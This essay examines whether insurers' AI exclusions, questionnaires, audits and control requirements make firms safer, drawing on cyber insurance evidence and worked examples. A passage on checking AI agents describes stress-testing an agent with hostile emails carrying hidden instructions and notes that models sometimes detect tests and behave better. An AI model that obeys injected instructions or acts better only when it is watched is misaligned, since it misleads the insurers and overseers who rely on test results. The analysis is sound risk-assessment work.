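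CSIS objects more to how insurers use this power than to their having it. A building owner who can't get fire insurance can install sprinklers and apply again. Under a blanket exclusion, a flats firm that caps its agent's payments and tests it every month is refused cover just like a firm that does neither. In CSIS's account, insurers of workplaces, cars and computer networks eventually offered cover to clients who met certain conditions. For AI, insurers have started with exclusions, and only a few specialists offer cover.

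CSIS supports this with an assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. Generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and had difficulty with five. The association also compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy, and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available.

The second comparison is less alarming than it looks, because a firm needs only one policy to cover a given risk. If each of the 14 risks were covered by exactly one of the eight policies, 98 of the 112 combinations would still be marked as excluded. The association did find some risks that no standard policy covers, which is a better reason for concern than the total number of exclusions.

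"Prohibited" is also too strong for most exclusions. A firm that rents out flats can still run its AI agent if its policy excludes AI, and it remains insured if somebody slips on the stairs, whereas most terminals turn away an uninsured oil tanker. The tanker comparison works better for a firm whose customers insist on AI cover. CSIS concedes that most existing policies still cover AI, so its argument is largely a forecast.

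Kenneth Abraham, the co-author of Schwarcz's earlier critique of insurers, is more relaxed about this forecast. He and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance law scholar, argued in May that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber risk, and note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. CSIS replies that its proposals would bring that market years sooner. (Fathom, which promotes the licensed verifiers that CSIS recommends, sponsored the paper.)

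### The case for excluding AI

An insurer that covers a risk it can't price may be unable to pay its other clients. AI losses have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. One fault can also hit many clients at once. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites insurers that guaranteed complex mortgage securities before 2008 but couldn't properly assess them. Some later needed government bailouts. The post opposes blanket exclusions, but its example is a good argument for insurers to refuse risks they can't assess.

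An exclusion can also keep the rest of a policy available. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". The flats firm would probably rather have a policy that covers fires and falls but not its agent than no policy at all. Clients without agents also benefit, because under silent coverage their premiums help pay for losses caused by other people's agents.

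Finally, a firm that has to pay for its own losses has more reason to prevent them. Riedenstein, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks insurers' retreat could give the AI industry an incentive to improve safety standards, which research institutes have struggled to do. She expects the retreat to slow AI adoption at first.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions will mostly create "real confusion and uncertainty". He told analysts in October that there had been very few AI claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI often just changes an existing risk, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle it" from the other causes of a loss.

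Marsh has an interest in this argument because its clients want broad cover, but the ceiling example suggests Studer is right. An old pipe, a slow booking and perhaps a careless plumber all contributed to one injury. As agents take over more routine work, an exclusion for anything connected with AI could eventually remove cover for most of what a business does. A narrower exclusion, such as one for unapproved payments above a stated limit, would leave less room for dispute.

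### Does losing cover make firms more careful?

In the earlier worked example, an agent may cause a $10 million loss to outsiders, and a $120,000 control cuts the yearly probability of that loss from 5% to 3%. Suppose two firms, one with $20 million in assets and the other with $4 million, run such an agent under silent coverage, so neither saves anything by buying the control. Their insurer then excludes AI.

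The larger firm must now pay for the whole loss itself. The control saves it an expected $200,000 a year, so it uses the agent only with the control. The control and the remaining risk together cost $420,000 a year, so the firm keeps the agent if its work is worth $450,000 a year but switches it off if the work is worth only $300,000.

The smaller firm still doesn't buy the control, because it can lose only its $4 million. It keeps running the unprotected agent in both cases, since the expected cost to its owners is $200,000. If something goes wrong, the victims can recover at most $4 million, whereas the old policy might have paid all $10 million. So the exclusion removes moral hazard at the firm that can pay, but at the judgment-proof firm it mostly moves the loss to the victims.

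A customer can change the smaller firm's mind by demanding proof of cover, because losing a big contract hurts even a firm with few assets. The broker Gallagher warns builders in *What construction companies should know* that ISO's broadest exclusion can affect contract compliance, bids and prequalification with public bodies. A builder bidding on a school project might have to buy separate AI cover or keep its scheduling agent off the job, but only if the school notices the exclusion.

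As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public example of a firm that delayed, restricted or dropped an AI agent because an insurer had excluded it. CSIS predicts that adoption will "undoubtedly slow" if the exclusions spread, but it doesn't name a firm that has slowed adoption. Riedenstein cites business advisers who recommend keeping humans in charge of important decisions in case insurers withdraw cover, but she doesn't show that companies took the advice. The lack of examples is weak evidence against the theory, since the exclusions are new and few firms would announce such a decision.

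A Geneva Association survey about generative AI also doesn't show whether companies would use AI differently without cover. It questioned 600 people who buy insurance for companies. More than 90% expressed a need for cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But insurers fund the association, and respondents could say they would pay more without having to do so.

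### Firms that don't know they have lost cover

An exclusion can't make a firm more careful if the firm doesn't know about it. Erin Kenneally told Cyber Insurance News in November that many companies had lost protection "unbeknownst to them", often without notice. Kenneally runs a company that aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if people worry about this, and she gave no figure for the number of companies affected. She also cautioned that filing an exclusion is not the same as using it.

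But her claim is plausible. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may reduce cover through revised forms and narrower definitions instead of one conspicuous AI exclusion. The manager who gives an agent new permissions may also never see the insurance policy, and whoever renews the policy may not know the agent exists.

This would be the worst outcome in the worked example. The firm with $20 million would still expect its insurer to pay, so it would skip the control, as an insured firm would, but it would have no cover. A well-publicised refusal to pay might lead other firms to check their policies, though only after somebody had suffered the loss.

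CSIS proposes that regulators set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether it covers AI, excludes it or does not address it. The proposal follows the Lloyd's rule on cyber risk, and Trout and colleagues support the same approach. CSIS admits that the rule would produce some new exclusions. The rule would still be an improvement, because a firm that knows about a gap can buy other cover or restrict its agents.

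### Cover in return for controls

Several proposals would keep the threat of exclusion but give firms a way to avoid it. The post on the OECD's site proposes that insurers make AI risk management a condition of full cover, including testing, documentation and incident response plans. Insuraviews' presenters predict that some insurers will use "carve-backs" to restore part of the excluded cover for AI use that the client discloses and an outsider can audit. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June.

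The flats firm's policy might exclude every agent except those on an agreed list. To get on the list, an agent would need a cap on its payments, a recent test with realistic repair requests, and a rule that sends any report of water or gas to a person immediately. The firm would then have to find out which agents it has, and would know what it had to do to insure them. A judgment-proof firm might still prefer to run its agent uninsured unless a customer or a law required cover.

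The list would need to include the right controls. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard cyber controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software patches, would not have helped in 329 of them. This is one person's judgement and covers only public incidents, but the reasoning is sound. A password can confirm that an agent is allowed into the booking system, but it can't confirm that a repair booked for next week is soon enough for a leaking ceiling.

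CSIS proposes that states license the organisations that check these controls, so that insurers could rely on their findings. Connecticut's pilot is due to begin in July 2027. CSIS also suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to lower premiums or restore cover for systems that pass.

An Ohio bill that was still in committee in August would offer a stronger reward, with courts presuming that a verified firm isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked for. Claimants could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct or deception. Verified firms would probably be cheaper to insure, but partly because victims would find it harder to win claims against them. An insurer that expects to pay fewer claims also has less reason to care whether the verifier did its job.

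## Can an outsider tell working controls from good answers?

An insurer that covers only agents with a payment cap has to check whether the software really has the cap the client reported. Outsiders can verify some controls. But most insurers still rely mainly on the client's own answers, and twenty years of cyber insurance have produced a fair amount of evidence about how far to trust those answers.

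### What cyber insurers ask

For *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, Adriko and Nurse (2024) collected 68 application forms that insurers and brokers in Britain, the United States and Australia used between 2016 and 2023, and matched each question to three published security standards. The average form had 26 security questions, though a few had fewer than five and one had 168.

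| Topic | Share of forms with at least one question on it |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | 84% |
| Encryption | 81% |
| Protection from malware | 79% |
| Control of users' access | 60% |
| A written security policy | 50% |
| Managing security incidents | 40% |
| Recovery after an attack | 4% |

The figure for recovery understates how much insurers asked about it, because the American standard behind the figure classes backups as protection rather than recovery, and many insurers did ask about backups. But most of them asked nothing about how the applicant would manage an incident, perhaps because insurers often supply the investigators and lawyers themselves.

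Insurers also tended to ask whether a safeguard existed instead of how well it worked. Most asked whether the applicant had a system for detecting intruders, for example, but Adriko and Nurse found no form with questions about how the applicant had set it up. A few questions were better, such as one insurer's question about whether the firm installed critical software fixes within 30 days of release. A firm can still answer incorrectly, but somebody has to look up the dates to answer it.

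Adriko and Nurse updated an earlier study of 24 British and American forms from 2008 to 2016. That study found that insurers concentrated on malware, backups and encryption, which reduce the losses they pay for, and largely ignored secure settings and inventories of hardware and software. Other answers depend on the inventory. A firm that doesn't know how many accounts it has can't know whether all of them use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

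Both samples contain only forms available to anyone online, and more than half of the 68 date from before 2020, when ransomware losses made insurers stricter. Insurers can also pay for follow-up interviews, scans or audits, but Adriko and Nurse think many rely mainly on the form, especially for small firms whose premiums don't justify much more work.

### Do insurers use better evidence when it exists?

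Specialist companies turn the results of outside scans into a security score for each firm. The scores are imperfect but help to predict incidents. Dingchen Ning, of the University of St. Gallen, studied whether insurers take account of the scores. The data came from one of the largest insurance brokers and covered American cyber insurance contracts sold between 2019 and 2022. Ning summarizes the results in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a Geneva Association report by Pain and Romanosky (2026).

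Firms with worse scores or past incidents were more likely to have insurance. This could mean that risky firms sought cover, or that insurers knowingly accepted them at higher premiums. To separate the two explanations, Ning used the broker's surveys, which recorded how firms rated their own security and whether they intended to apply for insurance. This part of the analysis covers only 2021 and 2022, when the surveys were most complete.

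Firms that had suffered an incident, or whose outside score had fallen, were more likely to want cover. A firm's rating of itself was a statistically significant predictor of whether it then obtained cover. The outside score was not, and it had no meaningful effect on the premium. Insurers mostly limited their risk by capping the amount of cover they sold, particularly to large firms.

These results suggest that a firm could help its insurance application more by improving its answers than by fixing weaknesses a scanner could see. They also suggest adverse selection, since riskier firms sought cover and insurers didn't charge them for the extra risk. Ning found no sign that firms became riskier after buying insurance, so moral hazard probably doesn't explain the pattern.

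Insurers may have had good reasons to ignore the scores, though. Usually only large insurers had access to them, and it takes years to learn whether a score is reliable. Scoring companies also sometimes revise old scores after an incident, so the scores in a researcher's data can look more accurate than the ones underwriters saw. A firm's own answers may also contain information about things that no outside scan can detect, such as staff training. And a small effect can fail to reach statistical significance. The data come from a single broker, and more insurers scan their clients now than in 2021.

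Even an accurate score would have little effect if the discount were small. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a firm that would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays out at most $100,000. The firm would be unlikely to spend the money.

Insurers do catch some bad risks. According to Pain and Romanosky, Allianz refused to cover an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access and had weak backups. But a missing control is much easier to spot than a badly installed one.

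### Marsh McLennan's signal strength

The best public attempt to find out which answers are worth anything comes from Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh. It matched clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with their later insurance claims, and for each question it calculated a "signal strength":

Signal strength = claim rate among firms answering no ÷ claim rate among firms answering yes

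If 4% of firms without a control make a claim and 2% of firms with it do, the signal strength is 2. A value of 1 means a firm's answer about the control doesn't help the insurer predict claims.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) introduced the measure, using a year of claims up to November 2021. Software that enforces secure settings across a firm's systems scored 5.58, far higher than anything else. A target of fixing serious software flaws within a week scored 2.19, and sending staff fake phishing emails at least once a year scored 1.76.

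Multi-factor authentication did surprisingly badly. Requiring it for remote logins scored 1.25, but requiring it for administrators' accounts scored 0.85 and for sensitive data 0.84. On the last two questions, firms that answered yes had slightly more claims than firms that answered no. The control presumably didn't cause the extra claims. Firms with more to steal may attract more attackers and also adopt it sooner, or some firms may have answered yes when only part of the company used it. Firms that answered yes to all three questions did better, scoring 1.44.

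The 5.58 score also needs caution. About 96% of firms said they enforced secure settings, so the score depends on the few that said they didn't. A firm that admits to not enforcing them when nearly every other firm does is probably badly run in other ways. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and warned that the scores can't be added or multiplied together for this reason.

By 2025, between 90% and 100% of firms reported using multi-factor authentication, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the control had therefore become less useful for telling firms apart. An underwriter learns little from asking applicants whether they use it, though it may still prevent many attacks.

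More detailed questions still helped. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that firms whose multi-factor authentication could resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions. The likelihood of a breach was also 10% lower for each additional 25% of a firm's laptops and workstations that had software to detect attacks on them. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, but most of the forms Adriko and Nurse studied had no questions about incidents.

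Marsh McLennan sells cyber insurance and security advice, so it benefits if clients believe that controls are worthwhile. The more basic limitation is that its data on controls come from questionnaire answers. The signal strength shows how useful a "yes" is to an underwriter, which can be quite different from how useful the control is to a firm that uses it properly.

### When some of the yeses are wrong

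In an invented example, 1,000 firms apply for cover and 950 say they have a certain control. Of those, 150 are wrong, perhaps because they forgot some old accounts. Firms with the control have a 2% chance of a claim, compared with 4% for firms without it.

| Group | Firms | Claim rate | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes, and have the control | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Said yes, but don't have it | 150 | 4% | 6 |
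| Said no | 50 | 4% | 2 |

The insurer can't tell the first two rows apart. It sees 22 claims from the 950 firms that said yes, a rate of about 2.3%, compared with 4% among the firms that said no. This gives a signal strength of about 1.7, but the true figure is 2.0 because the control halves the risk.

That error is fairly small. The bigger problem is that the form identifies only 50 of the 200 firms that lack the control. An insurer that charged those 50 more, or turned them away, would still cover the other 150 at the price meant for firms that have it.

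Chance makes the measure even less reliable. If only 50 firms say they lack a control, there is about a 40% probability that they will make one claim or none between them in a year, and the control would then probably look useless or even harmful. Marsh McLennan analysed thousands of firms, which helps, but as a control becomes nearly universal, fewer firms say they lack it and the estimate gets worse.

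The insurer could test all 950 firms that said yes. If it found the 150 mistaken ones and made them fix the problem, it would prevent about three claims a year. At $200,000 a claim, that would save $600,000, so the insurer could afford to spend about $630 on each firm. That is enough for an automated scan but far too little for an expert to spend a week inside the firm's systems. Relying on forms for small clients may therefore make business sense, even though it leaves many of them unprotected.

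### Travelers and the City of Hamilton

Insurers can also wait to check the answers until there is a claim. In July 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack in May. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for remote access and administrators' accounts. Travelers alleged that it had used it only to protect its firewall. By the end of August the two sides had agreed to void the policy from its start, so the court never ruled on whether the answers were false or whether a false answer of this kind would have justified cancelling the policy.

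Hamilton, Ontario, lost its insurance claim in a different way. In February 2024 attackers disabled about 80% of the city's network and demanded a ransom of roughly C$18.5 million, which the city refused to pay. City staff told councillors in July 2025 that the attack had cost C$18.3 million so far, and that the insurer had refused the claim because the city had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication. The policy excluded losses whose root cause was the lack of that control.

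Travelers' case depended on what the manufacturer had said when it applied, whereas Hamilton's claim failed because of the state of its network when the attackers got in. An exclusion like Hamilton's is harsher, but it gives the client a reason to keep the control working all year, because a truthful application doesn't protect a client that later switches the control off.

Refusals like these are probably uncommon. Pain and Romanosky cite the broker Willis Towers Watson, which examined 4,650 cyber claims from more than 90 countries and found that 92% of the losses clients reported fell within their cover. The figure doesn't show how many of those losses insurers paid in full, or how many of the other 8% were not covered because of a false answer or a missing control.

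### Does the threat improve controls or only answers?

A client has a reason to exaggerate. *Cyber-Insurance as a Signaling Game* (Laszka, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) considers applicants who may understand their own security well but gain from misreporting it. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) adds an insurer that can audit the client's security after a claim. The example below uses invented numbers to show why such audits may not be enough.

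A firm can install a control for $12,000 a year. Its insurer takes $5,000 off the premium if the firm says it has the control. Without the control, the firm has a 4% chance of a $500,000 loss, which the insurer will pay unless it discovers that the firm's answer was false. The table shows each option's expected yearly cost to the firm, on top of the discounted premium.

| What the firm does | Insurer audits one claim in ten | Insurer audits every claim |
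|---|---|---|
| Falsely answers yes | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Honestly answers no | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Installs the control and answers yes | $12,000 | $12,000 |

With few audits, the false answer is cheapest. If the insurer audits every claim, the firm answers honestly but still doesn't install the control, because admitting that it has none costs only $5,000. To get the control installed, the insurer must also refuse to cover firms that answer no. A firm whose customers require insurance would then install the control for $12,000 rather than lie at a cost of $20,000. But if the insurer refused those firms and rarely audited claims, it would mostly get more false answers.

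Policy wording has tended to encourage honesty more than security. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* cites a 2017 study that found few policies had exclusions prescribing security procedures, but most excluded "dishonest acts". A client with such a policy could reasonably decide that describing its weaknesses accurately was safer than fixing them.

More careful answers can still lead to better controls. A manager who has to sign a statement about every administrator's account may ask someone to check them, and a firm that finds three unprotected accounts will often protect them. Answering carefully wouldn't improve controls at a firm that already knew about the gap and had decided not to pay to fix it.

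Insurers' requirements seem to make firms buy security products. In a survey by the security company Delinea, which Pain and Romanosky cite, about 96% of companies had bought at least one such product before their insurer approved them for coverage. Delinea sells these products, and the survey doesn't show how many buyers set them up properly.

Cancelling a policy after an attack also comes too late for the people the attack harmed. Some of them may have dealt with the firm partly because it was insured, and they had no way to check what it wrote on its application.

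### Checking an AI agent

Insurers' questions about AI agents could stop helping them tell careful firms from careless ones, as their questions about multi-factor authentication did. If insurers make a "yes" to "Does a person approve large payments?" a condition of cover, nearly every applicant will soon give that answer.

But an agent's logs are better evidence than a form. The insurer of the firm with 4,000 flats could ask what share of last month's payments above $1,000 had a manager's approval and how long the manager spent on each, and the firm could answer from the logs. If they show a manager approving 200 payments in five minutes, the insurer will know that the control exists but isn't working. The firm keeps the logs, so the insurer would also want to compare a sample with the bank's payment records.

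An insurer with read-only access to the agent's settings could inspect its permissions directly, seeing in a few minutes which bank accounts the agent can use and whether the agent can delete tenancy records. The insurer could then check the payment limit by having the agent try to pay $1,001 in a test account. Ordinary software enforces that limit, so if it blocks the payment today, it will almost certainly block the same payment tomorrow, provided nobody changes the settings.

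It takes many more tests to judge the agent's own behaviour. If the flats agent obeys hidden instructions in one of every 500 hostile emails, it has about a 55% chance of passing a test of 300 without a mistake. A fraudster who then sent it 1,000 would probably succeed at least once. A tester can repeat this kind of test thousands of times at little cost, but models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better, which makes a pass weaker evidence.

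A pass also goes out of date if the firm changes the model or the agent's settings during the policy year. The insurer could check the permissions every night with a simple program and repeat the behavioural tests whenever the firm or its supplier reports a new model.

Past claims will help underwriters less with agents than they do in cyber insurance. Enforcing secure settings had the strongest signal in Marsh McLennan's 2023 study and still ranked above incident planning in 2025, so a cyber underwriter could learn something from old data. For agents, human approval might have a signal strength of 2 among firms using this year's models and a very different one among firms using next year's. If new models make fewer obvious mistakes, managers may stop reading what they approve.

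Customers can often notice a failed control more easily than insurers can. A bank that rents an agent to handle disputed card charges can compare each refund with the cardholder's complaint. It doesn't have to infer from a questionnaire or an auditor's report whether the agent works, though it may still miss a rare and expensive failure that hasn't happened yet.

An insurer could get much of the same information by asking for it, but Ning's results suggest that the insurer might not use it. Some large insurers probably had access to outside scores, and the premiums still barely reflected them.

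## Do insurers' requirements reduce losses?

Even when an insurer verifies every control, its requirements reduce losses only if they lead firms to adopt controls they wouldn't otherwise have adopted, and those controls prevent harm. The harm prevented must also exceed any extra harm from firms that take less care because they are insured. Cybersecurity researchers have evidence on each of these conditions, though mostly from separate studies of different firms.

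### Do requirements change what firms do?

Several surveys suggest that they do. Besides the Delinea survey of security purchases, Pain and Romanosky cite a 2024 survey by Sophos, another security company, in which 76% of companies said they had invested more in security to apply for insurance. In a survey that the insurer At-Bay commissioned, more than 70% of respondents called cyber cover important or critical and reported spending more on security over the previous year.

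Delinea and Sophos sell security products and At-Bay sells insurance, so all three benefit from these answers. The respondents also had to judge their own motives, and a manager who had already planned to replace the firm's antivirus software might honestly say that the insurance application prompted the change. The At-Bay figures don't show even a self-reported link between insurance and security spending, since a firm can value its insurance and spend more on security for unrelated reasons.

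Evidence from interviews is less encouraging. For *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) drew on 53 interviews with insurers, security companies, officials, academics and businesses, mostly in Britain. They found that insurance had some effects. One insurer reduced the excess (the part of a claim the client pays) if 80% of a small firm's staff completed a training course. A retailer's head of security learned from an insurer that the retailer was handling old data badly. But a financial firm said insurance would never change its security practices, and insurers admitted they felt unable to refuse claims or renewals even when clients had been negligent. MacColl and colleagues concluded that most of the market had used neither financial rewards nor security obligations to improve clients' behaviour, and that the hoped-for benefits had "yet to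 fully materialise".

The interviews took place between July 2020 and January 2021, just as ransomware losses were making insurers stricter, so they are better evidence about the earlier, lenient market than about today's. Nearly all insured firms now report using multi-factor authentication, which insurers began to insist on in those years. Insurers probably contributed to this, but software companies and regulators were recommending it too, and nobody seems to have measured how much difference each made.

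### Do the controls prevent attacks?

In Israel, a comparison of firms with and without good security controls makes the controls look harmful. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses a mandatory government survey to study six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. Firms with all six were about 10 percentage points more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year than similar firms without them.

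Some firms install controls after an attack, and firms that expect to be targets install more of them, so the controls presumably didn't attract the attackers. The survey didn't record when each firm installed its controls, so Gandal and colleagues needed an indirect way to find firms that had them before the attacks.

Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a firm more likely to have the controls but affects attacks only through them. Israel's cyber agency published a security guide of more than 140 pages in June 2017. The 2020–2021 survey asked firms whether they knew of the guide and had implemented it. Of the 993 that knew of it, 384 said they had implemented it fully. Gandal and colleagues treated full implementation as a sign that a firm was careful before the year in which the survey counted attacks.

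Other things being equal, the firms that had implemented the guide were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six controls. The published estimates imply that they were about 6 points less likely to have dealt with an attack. If the controls explain that whole difference, having all six lowers the probability of an attack by roughly 38 points (6 divided by 15, using unrounded figures). For large firms with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, the probability would fall from 80% to 42%.

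That would be a huge effect, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that careful firms do differently. A firm that works through a 140-page guide may also hire better staff and respond to warnings faster, and if those things prevent attacks, the estimate for the controls is too high. Gandal and colleagues identify a bias in the other direction, since some firms may have implemented the guide because of an attack.

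The survey also counted failed attempts as incidents. Only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident reported any harm, so the study couldn't test whether controls reduced losses.

For insurers, the most interesting numbers may be the simple percentages of firms that had dealt with an attack:

| | Fully implemented the guide | Did not fully implement it |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six controls | 47% | 65% |
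| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to timing, because the 65% group includes more firms that added controls after an attack. The same controls may instead work better at firms that take security seriously, and the data can't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, a firm that installs controls only because its insurer insists may get less protection than the study suggests.

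A study of American hospitals by Kwon and Johnson (2014), which Gandal and colleagues cite, supports the timing explanation. Hospitals that invested in security before suffering a breach were less likely to have one later. But recent ransomware claims show that how a firm runs a control also matters. In 2025 a criminal group called Akira caused more than 40% of the ransomware claims at At-Bay. According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), 60% of Akira's victims had leading software for detecting attacks on their computers. The only victims that avoided having all their files locked also had people monitoring that software day and night. At-Bay sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in the finding, but the finding is plausible because detecting an attack does little good if nobody responds.

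### Does insurance replace spending on defence?

Even if controls work, insured firms might cut back on other precautions. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* models a firm that first decides how much to spend on preventing a breach and then, if one happens, on limiting the damage. In most cases, insurance leads the firm to spend less on prevention and more on its response, because the insurer pays part of the response bill.

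The total loss can then rise or fall. Suppose an uninsured firm has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost $1 million, an expected loss of $100,000. With insurance, the firm takes less care and the chance rises to 13%, but a faster response cuts the cost to $700,000. The expected loss falls to $91,000 even though breaches are more common. If the chance rose to 15% instead, the expected loss would be $105,000.

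For AI agents, whether insurers' requirements reduce losses probably depends on the type of mistake. If an agent pays a fake plumber, a quick response may get the money back. At-Bay's clients recovered at least some of the funds 70% of the time when they reported a fraud within three days. If an agent emails tenants' bank details to a stranger, a good response can warn the tenants but can't undo the disclosure.

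The model leaves out discounts and other rewards for prevention, on the grounds that they are uncommon in cyber insurance. Its premium is therefore close to the flat one in the earlier worked example, which gave a firm no reason to buy a control. In an older model by Ogut and colleagues (2011), which the paper cites, insurance can increase prevention if the insurer can base the contract on how much prevention the firm undertakes. In theory, then, whether insurance increases prevention depends mostly on whether the insurer can see the firm's controls.

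*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), a working paper on large American listed companies, found that those with cyber insurance had about 2.6 times the odds of suffering a breach as those without, after adjusting for size, debt and other characteristics. Oyima-Antseleve suggests that the insured companies were relying on insurance instead of improving their defences.

The link between insurance and breaches is weak evidence of moral hazard, and Oyima-Antseleve acknowledges that it doesn't show causation. The paper counts a company as insured if its annual report mentions cyber insurance, and companies that expect attacks are more likely both to buy cover and to write about it. Because companies don't publish their security budgets, the paper substitutes general overheads and research spending, which at most companies have little to do with security. By those measures, insured and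 uninsured companies did not differ significantly in how their spending varied with their cyber risk.

Ning's study of a large broker's clients had better data on who was insured and found no sign that firms became riskier after buying cover. That result is the net effect of any loss of care and any benefit from insurers' requirements, so the two may have cancelled out, or both may have been small. It gives some reassurance about moral hazard, but it isn't evidence that insurance made firms safer.

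### Do better loss ratios show prevention?

Some insurers cite their own results. Corvus, a specialist cyber insurer, announced a loss ratio of 36% and called it the best in the industry. It credited year-round security advice to clients and software that matches prices to risks. Both could lower the ratio, but only the advice prevents attacks.

An insurer can also have low losses by luck. Imagine 200 insurers with identical clients and requirements. Each collects $10 million in premiums and expects 20 claims of $250,000, a loss ratio of 50%. In a given year, some will have 14 claims and others 26. The quarter of insurers with the fewest claims will have an average loss ratio of about 36%, although none of them prevented anything. Real claims vary in size, so the gap would be wider.

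Comparing the best quarter with the market average exaggerates the gap further, because a few very poor results can raise the average. Global insurance supervisors found an average cyber claims ratio of 68% across 15 insurers, but a handful of outliers drove it up, according to Insurance Day's *Cyber 'more profitable than other lines'*.

If skill explains the best results, the same insurers should lead year after year. The little public evidence shows large swings in insurers' results. AIG's loss ratio fell from 131.8% in 2021 to 47.8% in 2022, according to Carrier Management (2023). AIG may have made real improvements, but nobody could have predicted its 2022 ratio from its 2021 ratio. NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, has published loss ratios for the 20 largest cyber insurers, so researchers could check whether the leaders stay ahead, but no published study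 appears to have done this.

Even if an insurer's claims stay lower than its rivals', the reason could be that it chose safer clients. An insurer that turns away every firm with weak security will have fewer claims, but those firms may buy cover elsewhere and suffer the same attacks. Insurers can also lose their safer clients. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* reports that some large companies with strong risk management have left the market to insure themselves through captives. The insurers they left will have worse claims records even if no client has become less careful.

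Prices also affect the ratio. The first two columns of figures below come from the American Academy of Actuaries (2025), and the third is their product.

| Year | US cyber premiums | Loss ratio | Approximate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | 45% | $1.0 billion |
| 2020 | $2.74 billion | 67% | $1.8 billion |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 67% | $3.2 billion |
| 2022 | $7.22 billion | 45% | $3.2 billion |
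| 2023 | $7.18 billion | 42% | $3.0 billion |

The loss ratio improved sharply in 2022, the year after insurers began to demand better controls, because premiums rose by half while total losses hardly changed. The loss totals are rough, since loss ratios use premiums earned during the year and the table shows premiums written. If the extra premium came mostly from new clients, losses per client fell, and the new controls may have helped. If it came mostly from higher prices, losses per client didn't fall much. InsuranceNewsNet reported that the rating agency AM Best credited the improvement to a combination of higher prices, stricter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks.

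The loss ratio has since worsened, reaching 53% in 2025. Prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims Hit Loss* (2026). Because prices affect the ratio, neither its recent rise nor its fall in 2022 is good evidence of whether controls work.

### What recent claims show

Counting claims avoids the problem of prices. The most encouraging figures are in *Tackling Ransomware* (2025), by the insurance broker Aon. Among firms with revenue below $1 billion, ransomware claims became 40% less frequent between the second quarters of 2021 and 2024, while the firms' security scores improved by an average of 22%. Aon thinks better controls may have contributed to the decline.

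The timing makes this less convincing. The fall came in the first of those three years, and ransomware claims then rose steadily for the next two. At-Bay had a similar dip in 2022 and attributes it partly to the war in Ukraine, which disrupted criminal groups in Russia and Ukraine. Among larger companies, ransomware claims became more frequent even as controls improved. Aon suggests that criminals tailor their attacks on big companies, and that one questionnaire can't describe a very large network. It acknowledges that matching each firm's controls with its own claims would have improved the study.

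Corvus had earlier reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020, after it began scanning clients for weaknesses that ransomware groups were exploiting. This drop is harder to explain by a lull in crime, because ransomware claims were surging across the market at the time. MacColl and colleagues, who were sceptical of most such reports, accepted it as a tangible benefit. But the figure covers only six months, comes from the insurer itself, and lacks a comparison group of clients that weren't scanned.

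More recent data show little sign of an overall fall in losses. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows that American claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000, while the number of policies stayed flat. Aon's American clients reported 22% more incidents that year, but the average payment fell by 77%, according to Aon's *Cyber Risk Insurance Market Remains Buyer-Friendly*. At-Bay's claims became 7% more frequent in 2025, and the average claim reached a record $221,000. Its ransomware claims were about as frequent as in 2024 but cost 16% more on average.

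Some of these changes have nothing to do with security. At-Bay's increase in frequency came largely from liability claims, which rose by 70%. Many were class actions or lawsuits under a California privacy law. Such suits can succeed even if nobody has broken into a system, so multi-factor authentication doesn't prevent them.

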